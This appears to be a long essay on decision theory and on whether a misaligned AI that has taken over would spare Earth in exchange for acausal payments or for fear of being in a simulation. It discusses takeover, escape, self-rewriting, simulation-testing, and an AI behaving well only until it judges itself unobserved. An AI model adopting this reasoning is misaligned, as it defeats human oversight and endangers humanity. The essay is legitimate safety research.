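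One entry is uncertain because CDT requires a physical link between the AI's policy and the reward. If the humans who won had captured this particular AI and read its policy from its code, its policy would cause the reward, and the AI would spare Earth. If they had only worked out what such an AI would have been like, its policy would have no effect on them, and it would take Earth. In the other five rows, whether the AI updates determines whether it spares Earth.

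### Whether an updateless agent has to stay ignorant

On Yudkowsky's account, an updateless AI doesn't have to ignore the evidence that it has won. He objected to a forum post that made updatelessness sound like "refusing to learn things or being terrified of information". As he describes it, the AI learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted it to react in that branch. It never needs to remain ignorant, because knowing more doesn't spoil its coordination with its earlier self or with its selves in other branches.

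The AI with four policies finds out how it won, then decides whether to spare Earth based on what it learns. It doesn't drop the bargain just because it won, since the policy of taking Earth after any victory has a lower expected value.

Yudkowsky and Soares turn the charge against EDT. An EDT agent about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because she will take both boxes if she sees that one is full, and the predictor, who foresees this, will leave it empty. An EDT paperclip-maximizer has a similar reason to avoid learning whether it has won. At the odds used earlier (a one-in-five chance that humans win, ten planets from payers who never fail), sparing Earth is worth 1.2 planets to an AI that doesn't yet know who has won. If learning that it had won would make the AI take Earth, and payers can predict that, it would give up almost 1.2 planets to avoid finding out.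 An updateless AI loses nothing by learning the result, because it would spare Earth anyway.

The forum post's author accepted that he had caricatured updateless agents for a general audience, but said a problem remained. Letting your act depend on a piece of information helps in some situations and lets other people exploit you in others. An agent's prior determines which of these it expects, and no rule settles the question for every prior. Agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash badly. Yudkowsky's reply therefore refutes the idea that updateless agents avoid knowledge, but it doesn't show that they would do better on average than agents who update.

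### The commitment that nobody had to make

The most common argument for paying is that even CDT and EDT agents would have signed a contract to pay before they knew the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it must also be rational to behave as though one had committed to it. Other people respond to what they predict an agent will do, so a predictable agent gets the benefits of commitment without foreseeing every problem and arranging a contract for each. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use, whereas a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would stop following CDT in future problems of this kind.

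DiGiovanni answers that wanting to bind a later self gives that later self no reason to comply. Yudkowsky and Soares name the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce as causal decision theorists who likewise accept that a rational agent's plans can be inconsistent over time. Repeating that the AI would have signed the bargain doesn't advance the debate, so defenders of keeping such bargains have looked for cases in which refusing seems wrong even to someone who doesn't care about past plans.

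One attempt to make this case uses a card game in *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses money according to how far off he is, so he does best by stating what he believes. He is very good at reasoning about Alice, and they play only once.

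Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says p = 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, she can't hide a high one, because Bob will infer that her card is high when she doesn't show it.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card, hide a high one | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

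The updateless Alice keeps her low card hidden, even though showing it would save her 25 cents. This seems much less strange than handing money to Omega. People who want to keep secrets often refuse to answer even harmless questions, so that a refusal reveals nothing when the answer matters.

Never showing is also the better policy whatever the odds, as long as Bob knows them. If the chance of a high card is h, the average loss is h for showing low cards and h² for never showing, which is smaller whenever h is between 0 and 1. Whether the bargain is worthwhile, however, does depend on the odds.

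Still, the game shares the most important feature, which is that Alice, holding a low card, pays to benefit an Alice who drew a high one and doesn't exist. Someone who updates and cares only about the real world has to say that she should turn the card over, and that people whose opponents can predict them are just unlucky. DiGiovanni's position commits him to that unless Alice has bound herself or will play again. I suspect many people who would readily refuse Omega would hesitate here, though that may be because secrecy is a useful habit over many conversations, and Alice plays only once.

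### The mugging in which payers always come out ahead

A commenter on LessWrong proposed a version of counterfactual mugging that removes the sure loss. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would pay either way is certain to end up with $9,900, while someone who would never pay gets nothing. The commenter couldn't think of a case where an agent who ignores counterfactual selves is certain to do better, and took this as a sign that caring about them is more rational.

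Such cases are easy to construct if "caring" just means paying, since a symmetric version of No-mega would reward refusers. But an updateless agent would refuse on both sides in that version too, so the commenter's point holds for agents who choose policies.

Here is what you receive if the coin has landed tails.

| | You would have paid on heads | You would have refused on heads |
|---|---|---|
| You pay now | $9,900 | −$100 |
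| You refuse now | $10,000 | $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between you and the person you would have been on heads. Whatever that person chooses, you get $100 more by refusing, but if you both reason that way, you get nothing.

One reply in the discussion was that EDT might already be enough to justify paying. You and your counterpart think alike, so your paying on tails is strong evidence that you would have paid on heads, and therefore that you will get $10,000. Others doubted that the two choices are linked, since the counterpart sees a different side of the coin. One participant suggested asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the two situations would no longer be interchangeable and an agent would have to think about policies.

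If the choices are linked, however, someone who has updated on tails and cares only about the tails world can pay because she expects to receive $10,000 in that same world. DiGiovanni could pay for the same reason without retracting anything he has said. The symmetric mugging therefore doesn't test whether an agent should care about unreal worlds.

That reason isn't available to the victorious AI.

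| | AI-win world | Human-win world |
|---|---|---|
| The AI would spare Earth | N − 1 planets | 10 planets |
| The AI would take Earth | N planets | 0 planets |

An AI that spares Earth gives up resources in every world where it wins and gains only in worlds where it loses. In worlds where humans win, they never ask it for anything, and no one rewards it in the worlds where it spares Earth. An AI that refuses the bargain can therefore agree that losing $9,900 for certain is foolish, pay in the symmetric case, and still take Earth. The bargain would be symmetric only if someone rewarded the victorious AI in its own world for what it would have done in another, and civilizations in worlds where humans won can't reach it there.

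Adding a second AI doesn't change the winner's choice. Suppose that a paperclip-maximizer and a staple-maximizer might each have won, and that each sets aside one planet for the other's goal where it wins. In any one world, the winner only gives up a planet and the loser only receives one, so an AI that knows it has won still gets nothing in return.

### What philosophers have objected

Some of the best-known objections predate FDT and come from the debate over taking one box in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis, Allan Gibbard and William Harper held that such problems unfairly punish rational behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to which boxes an agent will take, not to how the agent reasons. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior, and they know of no fair problem where FDT loses to a rival. The bargain seems fair in this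 sense, since payers reward any AI that they expect to spare Earth, whatever its reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness exactly. For example, if someone punishes anyone who acts as the FDT agent would, the punishment depends only on behavior, but only the FDT agent is bound to lose.

Causal decision theorists also argue from dominance, since taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more when their contents are held fixed. The case for taking Earth whether or not payers exist has the same form. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this argument assumes its conclusion. Holding the prediction fixed while changing the choice means imagining that a good predictor makes a mistake. An FDT agent holds different things fixed and never takes an option that is dominated by her own standard. Dominance therefore can't serve as a neutral test between the theories, but their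 reply doesn't establish what should be held fixed.

The philosopher William MacAskill illustrated the objection with an example in a 2019 forum post. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs you $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will kill you. A predictor who is now long dead put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box, and she is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box and dies. MacAskill thinks this choice is plainly wrong, because you know about the bomb and can avoid it for $100.

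By the agent's calculation, the policy of taking the left-hand box saves $100 in practically every case, and a life would have to be worth more than 10²⁶ dollars to outweigh that. Defenders can say that almost nobody who follows this policy ever meets the bomb, but MacAskill's point is that you have met it. The example has the same structure as the mugging, but it makes the policy's loss in the actual world as large as possible and the probability of that loss as small as possible. FDT therefore looks much worse here than in the bargain, where the AI gives up one planet out of N. But the size of the loss can't decide the question of principle, so anyone who thinks the bomb refutes FDT should expect a rational AI to take Earth.

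Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, described a case in which FDT agents seem to do badly by their own preferred measure. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the FDT agent has children and is miserable, while the CDT agent stays childless and happy.

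Whether FDT loses here depends on whom you count. Among people alive to make the decision, those who follow CDT are happier. If you also count everyone who would never have been born, a family that follows FDT does better by the preferences in the example. Yudkowsky and Soares regard their most important argument as the one that FDT agents end up with more of what they want. That argument faces the same disagreement over what counts as winning.

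Another objection is that an FDT agent must be deluded about causation, since she acts as if she could control mathematical functions or the past. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a CDT agent in a deterministic world also chooses by imagining things that can't happen, because she compares several acts when only one is physically possible. In their view, the useful question is which imagined alternatives lead to good results.

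MacDermott and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty, which they call FDT's epistemic problem. A CDT agent can learn from experiments what an act causes, but nobody can say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what else would change if its decision procedure had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this may be the largest open problem for their theory, and note that people do reason informally about being predicted. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that EDT without updating can usually replace FDT, because it needs only ordinary correlations between policies and outcomes. An AI that follows this version of EDT also spares Earth, so the case for the bargain doesn't depend on solving FDT's problem, although the AI would still need some evidence about how well payers predict.

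### Dai's doubts

Dai has become less confident in the theory he proposed. In 2023, he wrote that the updateless line of thinking might have interested more academic philosophers if its supporters had presented it as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized, instead of as a clear advance. He wasn't sure that UDT was even on the right track, and he listed seven problems that he thought nobody had definitively solved:

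1. UDT assumes that its agents' values don't depend on their place in the world, but humans' values seem to.
2. Agents may race to commit themselves before others do, even by thinking less, and the obvious way to be updateless about logical facts doesn't clearly work.
3. UDT turns questions about how likely you are to be one observer instead of another into questions of preference, and Dai didn't know whether that was right or where the preferences would come from.
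4. CDT agents do better than UDT agents in a population that consists mostly of UDT agents.
5. Game theory among UDT agents is more confusing than anything CDT agents face.
6. A UDT agent can read its own source code, and humans can't, so it is unclear how humans should reason about whose decisions go with theirs.
7. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of what would follow if a decision procedure returned something that it doesn't in fact return.

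The fourth problem bears most directly on whether UDT agents do better. Suppose that 99 UDT agents and one CDT agent pair off at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the twin case. Nobody knows who the CDT agent is. The UDT agents cooperate, because each will almost certainly meet someone who reasons the same way, and they get about $990,000 each on average. The CDT agent defects and gets $1,001,000. That agent would be making a mistake if it adopted UDT, and it might not want to hand its decisions to a UDT agent either.

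Another commenter thought this was not a problem specific to UDT, since it always helps to have people believe your choices match theirs when they don't. That may be right, but it means an AI does best if it takes Earth while payers believe the AI would have spared it.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy answered that her research program had made progress on these problems and had reinforced the intuition behind UDT. Dai remained skeptical, since solutions in philosophy that look close often turn out not to be. In the 2024 comment in which he told DiGiovanni that he no longer fully endorsed UDT, he was even more strongly against building it into AIs. The AIs would keep following it until they decided to stop, and if UDT approves of its own use, they never would.

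## The case that the AI bound itself before it won

An AI could keep the bargain even if nobody built it to be updateless. While the outcome is still open, an AI that updates on everything it learns can see that a promise to spare Earth is worth making. If humans have the usual one-in-five chance of winning and the winner always keeps its promise, the promise is worth 1.2 planets on average. If the AI can rewrite itself so that it will keep the promise, it should. Once it has won, it spares Earth because it rewrote itself to do so, whether or not it still sees a reason to.

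DiGiovanni, who would refuse to pay Omega after the toss, does not object to this kind of binding. MacDermott and colleagues similarly argue that CDT and EDT agents, who take both transparent boxes, would bind themselves beforehand to leave the $1,000 behind if they could.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a CDT agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent may rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy may rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4.

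At time 1, the agent turns itself into a cooperator, because both copies will inherit the change and it will get 2 points instead of 1. If it misses that chance, neither copy becomes a cooperator at time 3. Each copy still wants what the agent wanted at time 1, but it can no longer causally affect the other's choice, so it expects that becoming a cooperator would only lose it a point.

More generally, a CDT agent that rewites itself will forever follow the policy with the best effects as judged from the moment of the change. It does well against anyone who examines it afterwards, but still does badly against anyone who examined it earlier. Forum writers call this agent "son of CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, applies the idea to the original Newcomb's problem, in which the second box is opaque. Son of CDT takes one box if Omega examined the new agent, and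 both if Omega examined the parent and worked out what the parent would write. Any agents it builds keep the moment of the original change as their cut-off. Similarly, the causal agent in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) signs a contract to take one box only if Omega has not yet made its prediction.

The cut-off date can cost an AI a lot of money. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a rogue researcher who has a copy of an AI's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. Making the change would protect the AI, since the researcher could predict from the old code that it would make the change.

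The CDT agent declines the rewrite. It treats the AI that the researcher is modeling as a separate agent whose choice it can't affect. If the modeled AI would accept the rewrite, the virus never comes and the agent doesn't need protection. If the modeled AI would decline, the virus comes anyway, and accepting the rewrite would leave the agent unable to pay, so it would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If the agent is certain that the modeled AI would decline, it will even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

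Payers in other worlds, like the researcher, work from their own records of the AIs they nearly built, and no signal from the AI that won can reach them. A CDT agent considering whether to bind itself toward them will reason that their model of it either binds itself or doesn't, and that changing its own code can't affect which. Either way, it keeps one more planet by not binding itself. Payers who model this reasoning correctly will give it nothing.

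It does have a reason to bind itself toward humans who might defeat it later. Suppose the AI rewrites itself and attempts a takeover, and humans stop it and read its code. The rewrite is then among the causes of what they find there and of what they do about it. Let s be the share of the humans' chance of winning that takes this form. The CDT agent binds itself if

p·s·r·b > (1 − p)·c.

At the usual odds, s has to be above 0.4 if payers never fail. That is a high threshold, because s excludes every history in which humans aligned their AI from the start. The humans would also have to reward an AI that had just attacked them.

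### What an EDT agent would turn itself into

An EDT agent doesn't need the payers to find out about the change. If it rewrites itself, that is strong evidence that an accurate model of it would do the same. So while the outcome is still open, binding itself is evidence that payers who model it well will pay, including those whose records predate the change.

This makes the EDT agent's successor, "son of EDT", look much like an updateless agent, but the two can behave differently. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each design a successor, and each successor then decides whether to pay $1 so that the other gets $10. Alice can deploy either a successor that always keeps its dollar or an updateless EDT agent. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless agent, and that two such agents would almost certainly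 choose alike. Her updateless successor would therefore pay, for an expected gain of about −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4. But Alice's choice of successor gives her no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do. She deploys the successor that never pays, because it leaves her a dollar better off whatever Bob has deployed.

Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent builds successors to benefit the parties whose choices were linked with its own when it built them, regardless of whose choices are linked with the successor's. The example assumes that nobody can predict anybody else. Payers do predict the AI, so the example doesn't count directly against the bargain, and Finnveden notes that the updateless successor would be a much better choice if each side could see what the other had deployed. But Finnveden's conclusion does mean that payers have to be good at predicting the AI's early decision to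 bind itself, not just what a far more capable AI would want after its victory.

Those two decisions may have little to do with each other. In the comments under Demski's post *In defense of open minded UDT*, one reader who had taken up this argument compared a human who programs an early AI to do something with a superintelligence that decides to do the same thing 1,000 years later, on a computer the size of Jupiter. The reader expected the human's decision to correlate with those of other humans and evolved species, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences. Demski replied that he would want to assume that the environment responds only to an agent's policy, not to how the agent arrived at it. This assumption fits the bargain fairly well, because payers who reward any AI that would spare Earth have no reason to care whether it bound itself early or decided late.

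Finnveden also expects the successor to keep looking for evidence about its parent's links with others, and to adjust whom it benefits. A victorious son of EDT would then investigate how reliable the payers are before giving up a planet. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. At the usual odds, an AI that spares Earth whatever r is gains 0.2 planets on average. One that spares Earth only if it finds that r is 0.9 gains 0.5 × (1.8 − 0.8) = 0.5 planets on average. So an EDT agent would rather bind itself to a conditional promise, and humans in its world would survive only if it later found the payers reliable.

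### The mugging that comes as a surprise

All of this requires the AI to have bound itself in time. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes an agent that didn't in a 2017 post from his series on *acausal trade*. The agent understands that its choices are linked with other people's predictions, as an FDT agent does, but it still chooses each act by its effects. Omega appears without warning, explains counterfactual mugging and says that the coin has landed tails. Had the agent been warned, it would have rewritten itself to pay. Armstrong says that it "lucked out" and now has no reason to rewrite itself, because it would gain nothing by doing so.

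Armstrong then replaces the coin with the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. Most people are briefly uncertain of this while they work it out, so an agent could in principle hurry to bind itself before finishing the calculation. He thinks it should obviously just do the multiplication.

An AI that first thinks of the bargain after winning is in the same position as Armstrong's agent. But it could have bound itself earlier without ever having heard of the bargain. As Dai noted in a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, agents that expect their later selves to update often want to make them updateless. This doesn't commit the later self to a particular policy, so it can use its greater computing power to work out the best one. An AI might make this change for reasons that have nothing to do with humans, such as dealing with rival AIs, and after its victory the change would cover Earth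 as well. Armstrong expects any reasonable agent to make this sort of change early. If the AI started out as a CDT agent, though, the change would have a cut-off date and would not cover payers in worlds the AI can't reach.

Even an AI that binds itself in its first moments is too late for one kind of deal. Armstrong imagines Omega telling you that there was a 50% chance you would have come into the world with different and, to you, stupid values, and asks whether you now have any reason to serve them. You might have agreed to a trade before you existed, but agreeing would not have been profitable at any time in your actual life. He calls this insurance against non-existence, which "always arrives too late". He allows that if the other worlds are real and you care about them, the deal is ordinary acausal trade. It can also be profitable if a large network of agents enforces it.

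This matters for the bargain because in many human-win worlds the humans align their AI at the first attempt, and no paperclip-maximizer ever runs. If there is only one real world, an AI that wants paperclips knows from the start that it isn't in one of those worlds. Suppose the 20% chance of a human win is made up of a 15% chance that humans never build a misaligned AI and a 5% chance that they build one and stop it. Once the AI exists and knows what it wants, the chance that humans win is 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. That is below the 1/11 at which a reward of ten planets breaks even, so an EDT agent would refuse to bind itself even in its first minute. The reward would have to exceed 16 planets for it to accept.

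Here is how the two kinds of agent treat different payers, assuming that the payers model the AI well and offer enough.

| Who would pay | A CDT agent binds itself toward them | An EDT agent binds itself toward them |
|---|---|---|
| Humans who later defeat the AI and read its rewritten code | Yes | Yes |
| Humans who later defeat the AI but predict it only from an older copy | No | Yes |
| Humans in another real world, whose history split off earlier | No | Yes, though it might pay without binding itself |
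| Humans in a merely possible world where no misaligned AI ever ran | No | No |

Self-binding falls furthest short of updatelessness in the last row. An AI that was updateless from the start, with a prior that included those worlds, would count them in full.

### When the AI could have done it

The AI needs both a motive to bind itself and the ability to do it, and it may never have both at once. While it runs on a company's computers, it has a motive if humans have a decent chance of stopping it, but it probably can't alter its own code without somebody noticing and reversing the change. After escaping or seizing control, it could alter its code freely, but by then the humans' chances have fallen. If perfectly reliable payers offer ten planets, the AI loses its motive when those chances drop below 9%, which may be long before it is sure of victory. An AI that escapes early into a long struggle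 could have both the motive and the ability. Payers can also make the motive last longer by offering more. At 1,000 planets, it lasts until the humans' chance falls to about one in a thousand.

Committing as early as possible is also risky. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 forum post, an agent can't think through every possible commitment when it is created. It is also unsafe to let a new agent rewrite itself unless someone can undo the change and restart it. Its first beliefs may be badly wrong, and a commitment can make the mistake permanent. An AI that wrongly gives humans a 50% chance of winning would promise to spare Earth in return for two planets if humans win, expecting to gain half a planet. If the humans' real chance were 5%, the promise would lose 0.85 planets on average. The AI would do better to wait and learn more, but it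 may then learn that it is winning and no longer want to promise.

The post's own proposal is an agent that uses EDT to choose its commitments, based on everything it knows when it makes them. Such an agent should do well on problems it foresaw. That would be enough for the bargain if the AI came across the idea in time, which is plausible if it has read the forum threads about it.

The commitment also has to survive every change the AI later makes to itself. Demski says a property "tiles" if it persists as an agent changes itself or builds other agents. In *Understanding Trust*, he focuses on safeguards that humans put into an AI.

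He stresses that installing safeguards isn't enough, because the AI must also have no motive to remove them later, whether by rewriting itself or by manipulating people. In the bargain, the AI's earlier self takes the designers' place. If that earlier self adds a rule about Earth to a mind that otherwise wants only paperclips, the later AI will look for a way around the rule. It could probably also dismantle any guard that a weaker version of itself had set over the planet. The change has to alter what the AI wants or how it decides, so that the AI no longer wants to undo it. Matolcsi, whose own scheme depends on the AI rewriting itself early, admits that a lasting change of this kind basically requires the AI to solve alignment for itself. He adds that the AI would be wise to do that anyway before it builds smarter successors.

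### The payers have won too

A civilization that has aligned its AI is in much the same position as an AI that has won. Its own Earth is safe, and nothing it does with its planets can physically help people in worlds where the AI won. If those worlds are real, a civilization that reasons evidentially has some reason to hand over planets, because doing so is evidence that AIs elsewhere expected it to. If those worlds are only possible, CDT and EDT agents will both keep the planets, just as they would keep their money as Parfit's hitchhiker once they had reached the city. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* explains that a hitchhiker who follows EDT and notices that she isn't going to pay simply concludes that the driver misread her face.

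Matolcsi saw the difficulty in his own case. In 2024, he was afraid that AI would kill everyone he loved, so giving up a tiny fraction of the universe to prevent that seemed obviously worthwhile. A million years after a human victory, he might be unwilling to give up ten good planets. He therefore wanted to commit himself in advance, which he described as "just my current self yelling at my future self" to bail people out anyway.

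Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the argument later and carry out the scheme if it still seemed good. Shlegeris thought acausal trade could be very frightening and saw no need for strong commitments. Matolcsi agreed that a blanket promise would be unwise while nobody knows how to handle blackmail. But he suspected that a future self with nothing at stake would think it over and decide he was a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total well-being and so values the last planet as much as the first. He suggested promising to go through with the scheme if no serious new downsides appeared and the costs and benefits were still roughly what they had seemed in 2024.

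Dai's objection that nothing people do today can bind who they become after advanced AI applies to that wording too. Dai compared such commitments to a child's vow to spend a future fortune on toys. But Matolcsi replied that if the child had solemnly promised one hundred-millionth of the money ($10 of a billion-dollar fortune), the rich adult would usually keep his word.

Dai doubted this for two reasons. People might keep such a promise because they suspect they owe something to their former selves, but he didn't expect future people to think so. And a small fraction of a fortune seems like little to give up today because extra money buys less and less of what we want. He expected that to stop being true of future utilitarians who spend resources directly on what they value, so losing one part in a hundred million would matter much more to them.

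The second reason threatens the bargain as well as the promise. If humans value all planets equally and count a spared Earth as one of them, then even before they know who will win, they should offer at most (1 − p)/p planets, which is 4 when p is 0.2. The AI wants at least (1 − p)/(p·r), or 4/r. These amounts meet only if payers never fail (r = 1), and then neither side gains anything. A future self with such values could tell Matolcsi that the promise was a bad deal from the start. The bargain works only if humans value a living Earth at much more than one planet, and still do after they have won.

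Humans have one advantage over the AI here because they can speak first. A promise published in 2024 is in the past of every later world, whoever wins, so an AI that takes over can read it. Matolcsi gave this as his main reason for writing the post. Even a human who follows CDT would therefore have a reason to make a binding promise, if there were a way to make one. But the AI could learn from the text only that somebody made a promise, not whether it would be kept.

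One commenter thought this wouldn't matter much, because a young AI can't know whether the humans would follow through, so it would put the chance at one half and still take the deal. Ryan Greenblatt also thought commitments were mostly unnecessary, and expected that many people would in practice be willing to reward the AI. But the one half covers only the chance that humans keep their word, while r also includes the chance that they predict the AI correctly. At the usual odds, with a reward of ten planets, the two doubts combine like this.

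| Chance that humans follow through | Chance that they predict the AI correctly | r | Expected gain from sparing Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.6 planets |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 planets |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | −0.1 planets |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | −0.66 planets |

The bargain would work in the third row with an offer of 12 planets, and in the fourth with an offer of 58. Those amounts are trivial for a civilization that owns galaxies, but each increase makes the promise harder to keep for people who no longer feel they need the bargain.

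Not everyone has to keep the bargain. Matolcsi hoped that a small number of people who had lived through the arrival of advanced AI could provide the reward out of their own share. If 20 groups could each provide the whole reward, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 88%. With predictions that are right 70% of the time, r would be about 0.61, and sparing Earth would be worthwhile again. But the groups' choices would hardly be independent, since they would all have heard the same arguments for keeping the planets. If future humans come to agree on their values, as Soares seems to expect, the chance that anyone provides the reward could be close to the chance that everyone does.

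## The case that the AI cannot be sure it has won

The arguments so far assume that the AI knows it has won. But suppose humans succeeded in aligning their AI, and now run simulations of Earth in which a misaligned AI takes over, to see how it behaves. The simulated AI would see the same things as an AI that had really taken over. Any AI that appears to have just seized control therefore has to consider that humans may have won, and that it may be running on their computers while they decide whether to reward it.

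An AI that updates on its apparent victory can rule out worlds where humans won only if no AI in those worlds could have the same experience. If the humans who win run simulated takeovers, an AI can observe "I have taken over" whichever side won. The probability it assigns to a human win therefore doesn't fall to zero, which would have made every offer worthless to it. This holds even if there is only one real world.

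### From Dr. Evil to anthropic capture

Rolf Nelson pointed to a philosophical forerunner of this idea in a 2007 blog post, *Adam Elga on deterrence*. Elga's 2004 paper is about Dr. Evil, who learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't surrender if he were in Dr. Evil's position.

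Nelson wanted to deter a rogue AI that humans have no power over. He suggested convincing it that it might be in a simulation controlled by a powerful friend of humans, who would reward it for being nice to them and punish it for being mean. He admitted that no human would accept this reasoning, but thought a rogue AI might.

In his worked example, Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One of them would succeed, and the other would accidentally build a rogue AI that wants only to receive reward, but nobody can tell which is which. Before tossing a coin for the job, they announce that if they get a friendly AI, it will simulate the rogue AI the other person would have built, give it the observations it would have had, and shut it off unless it leaves people reasonably free. Suppose Alice is the one who would succeed. The rogue AI is then real if Bob wins the toss and simulated if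 Alice wins, but it receives the same observations in both cases.

Nelson gave the rogue AI a payoff of 1 for taking over and ignoring the humans, 0.999 for taking over and leaving them reasonably free, and 0 for being shut off. The AI should therefore leave them free if it thinks there is more than a one in a thousand chance that it is in the simulation. It judges each hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that would produce the AI's observations, and each extra bit halves the probability. The two histories differ mainly in whether the AI is the first powerful AI ever built or the second, so their programs should be about equally long. Even if the simulation's program were almost ten bits longer, the AI would still leave the humans free.

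This is close to counterfactual mugging, which Nesov published two years later. But Alice's friendly AI runs the rogue AI instead of only predicting it, so the rogue AI that makes the choice may also be the one that gets shut off.

Nelson's version relied on punishment. Others on SL4, the mailing list where he had raised the idea, recast it as cooperation between friendly and rogue AIs. Nick Bostrom called it "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's entry on the term describes it as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to do what its simulators would reward. Alexey Turchin then addressed the argument to the AI in *Message to Any Future AI*. He tells the AI that it is probably in a test of its benevolence, with an unknown number of simulations nested inside one another.

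### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi turned the idea into a detailed offer in 2024. If humans won, some of them would spend a small fraction of their resources simulating societies about to build advanced AI. The simulations would only have to fool a young AI, smart enough to take over but without far more capable successors yet. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the humans could set aside real planets, let life evolve there under a false sky, and monitor it with tiny robots.

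Once an AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch for what Matolcsi calls the approved behavior. The AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and must not otherwise harm people. It must then rewrite itself so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them. People must be able to live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and the AI may interfere only as much as needed to keep them from wiping themselves out. If the rewritten AI passes inspection, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, which it may use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone.

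The AI has to bind itself before it becomes much smarter or starts testing whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi's examples of tests are building very smart successors, starting to colonize space on a large scale, and running computations meant to strain the simulators' resources.

He also said what he personally would pay.

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans alone and binds itself | 10 planets |
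| Also makes improvements on Earth that people welcome | 10 more |
| Kills some people during the takeover | Less, in proportion to the deaths |
| Leaves only some humans alive, permanently free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs digital copies of their minds | 2 planets at most |
| Harms humans, or tests for a simulation before binding itself | None; at best, a server to run on |

The AI would have to guess the terms its actual simulators had in mind. Matolcsi thinks this is much like predicting which answer humans will upvote, which AIs already learn to do in training.

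He would ask more of an AI that wants only to survive. It would have to build a successor that is aligned with humans, apart from a guarantee to protect the old AI, and hand over power to it. The old AI would be certain to survive if it did this, would have a 50% chance if it merely left humans alone, and would have at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. Planets in another world are useless to such an AI, but simulators have the AI on their computers and can let it live.

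### Why a CDT agent might pay

A CDT agent refused the original bargain because it couldn't affect the payers. In a simulation it can, because they watch it spare Earth and reward it as a result. Let m be the probability it assigns to being in a payer's simulation. Sparing Earth gains b planets if it is in one and costs c planets if it isn't, so it spares Earth if

m·b > (1 − m)·c.

With ten planets on offer for one, m has to be above 1/11, or about 9%.

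The value of m depends on how the AI counts. Suppose every civilization that wins runs n simulations, and the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the victorious AIs that see what it sees, after weighting worlds by their prior probability. Then

m = p·n / (p·n + 1 − p),

where p is again the prior chance that humans win.

| Simulations per human victory (n) | m if p = 20% | m if p = 1% | Planets each civilization pays |
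|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 10 |
| 10 | 71% | 9.2% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 91% | 10,000 |

Whoever runs the simulations can therefore make up for poor odds by running more of them. But if an AI rules out only the hypotheses under which nobody would see what it sees, m stays equal to p however many simulations there are. Such an AI still spares humans if p is 20%, but if p is 1%, it refuses unless it is offered more than 99 planets in each simulation.

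Matolcsi suggests other ways to create doubt in an AI that thinks humans never had a chance. Payers could simulate humans who are worse coordinated than the real ones, or a smaller universe, so that the AI suspects there are more capable or richer civilizations outside. They could also tamper with the simulated AI's reasoning so that it calculates a very low chance of human success. A real AI that got the same result then couldn't trust it. Matolcsi wasn't sure this tampering would be ethical.

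### Why the AI has to bind itself early

The AI becomes surer that it is real as it expands, because simulators are less likely to simulate a larger world. If p = 20% and n = 10, a simulation is 2.5 times as likely as reality. If simulators would keep only one simulation in a hundred running until the AI reaches other galaxies, an AI that gets there should think there is about a 2.4% chance that it is in a simulation. That is below the 9% threshold, so an AI that had merely been behaving well would go back and take Earth.

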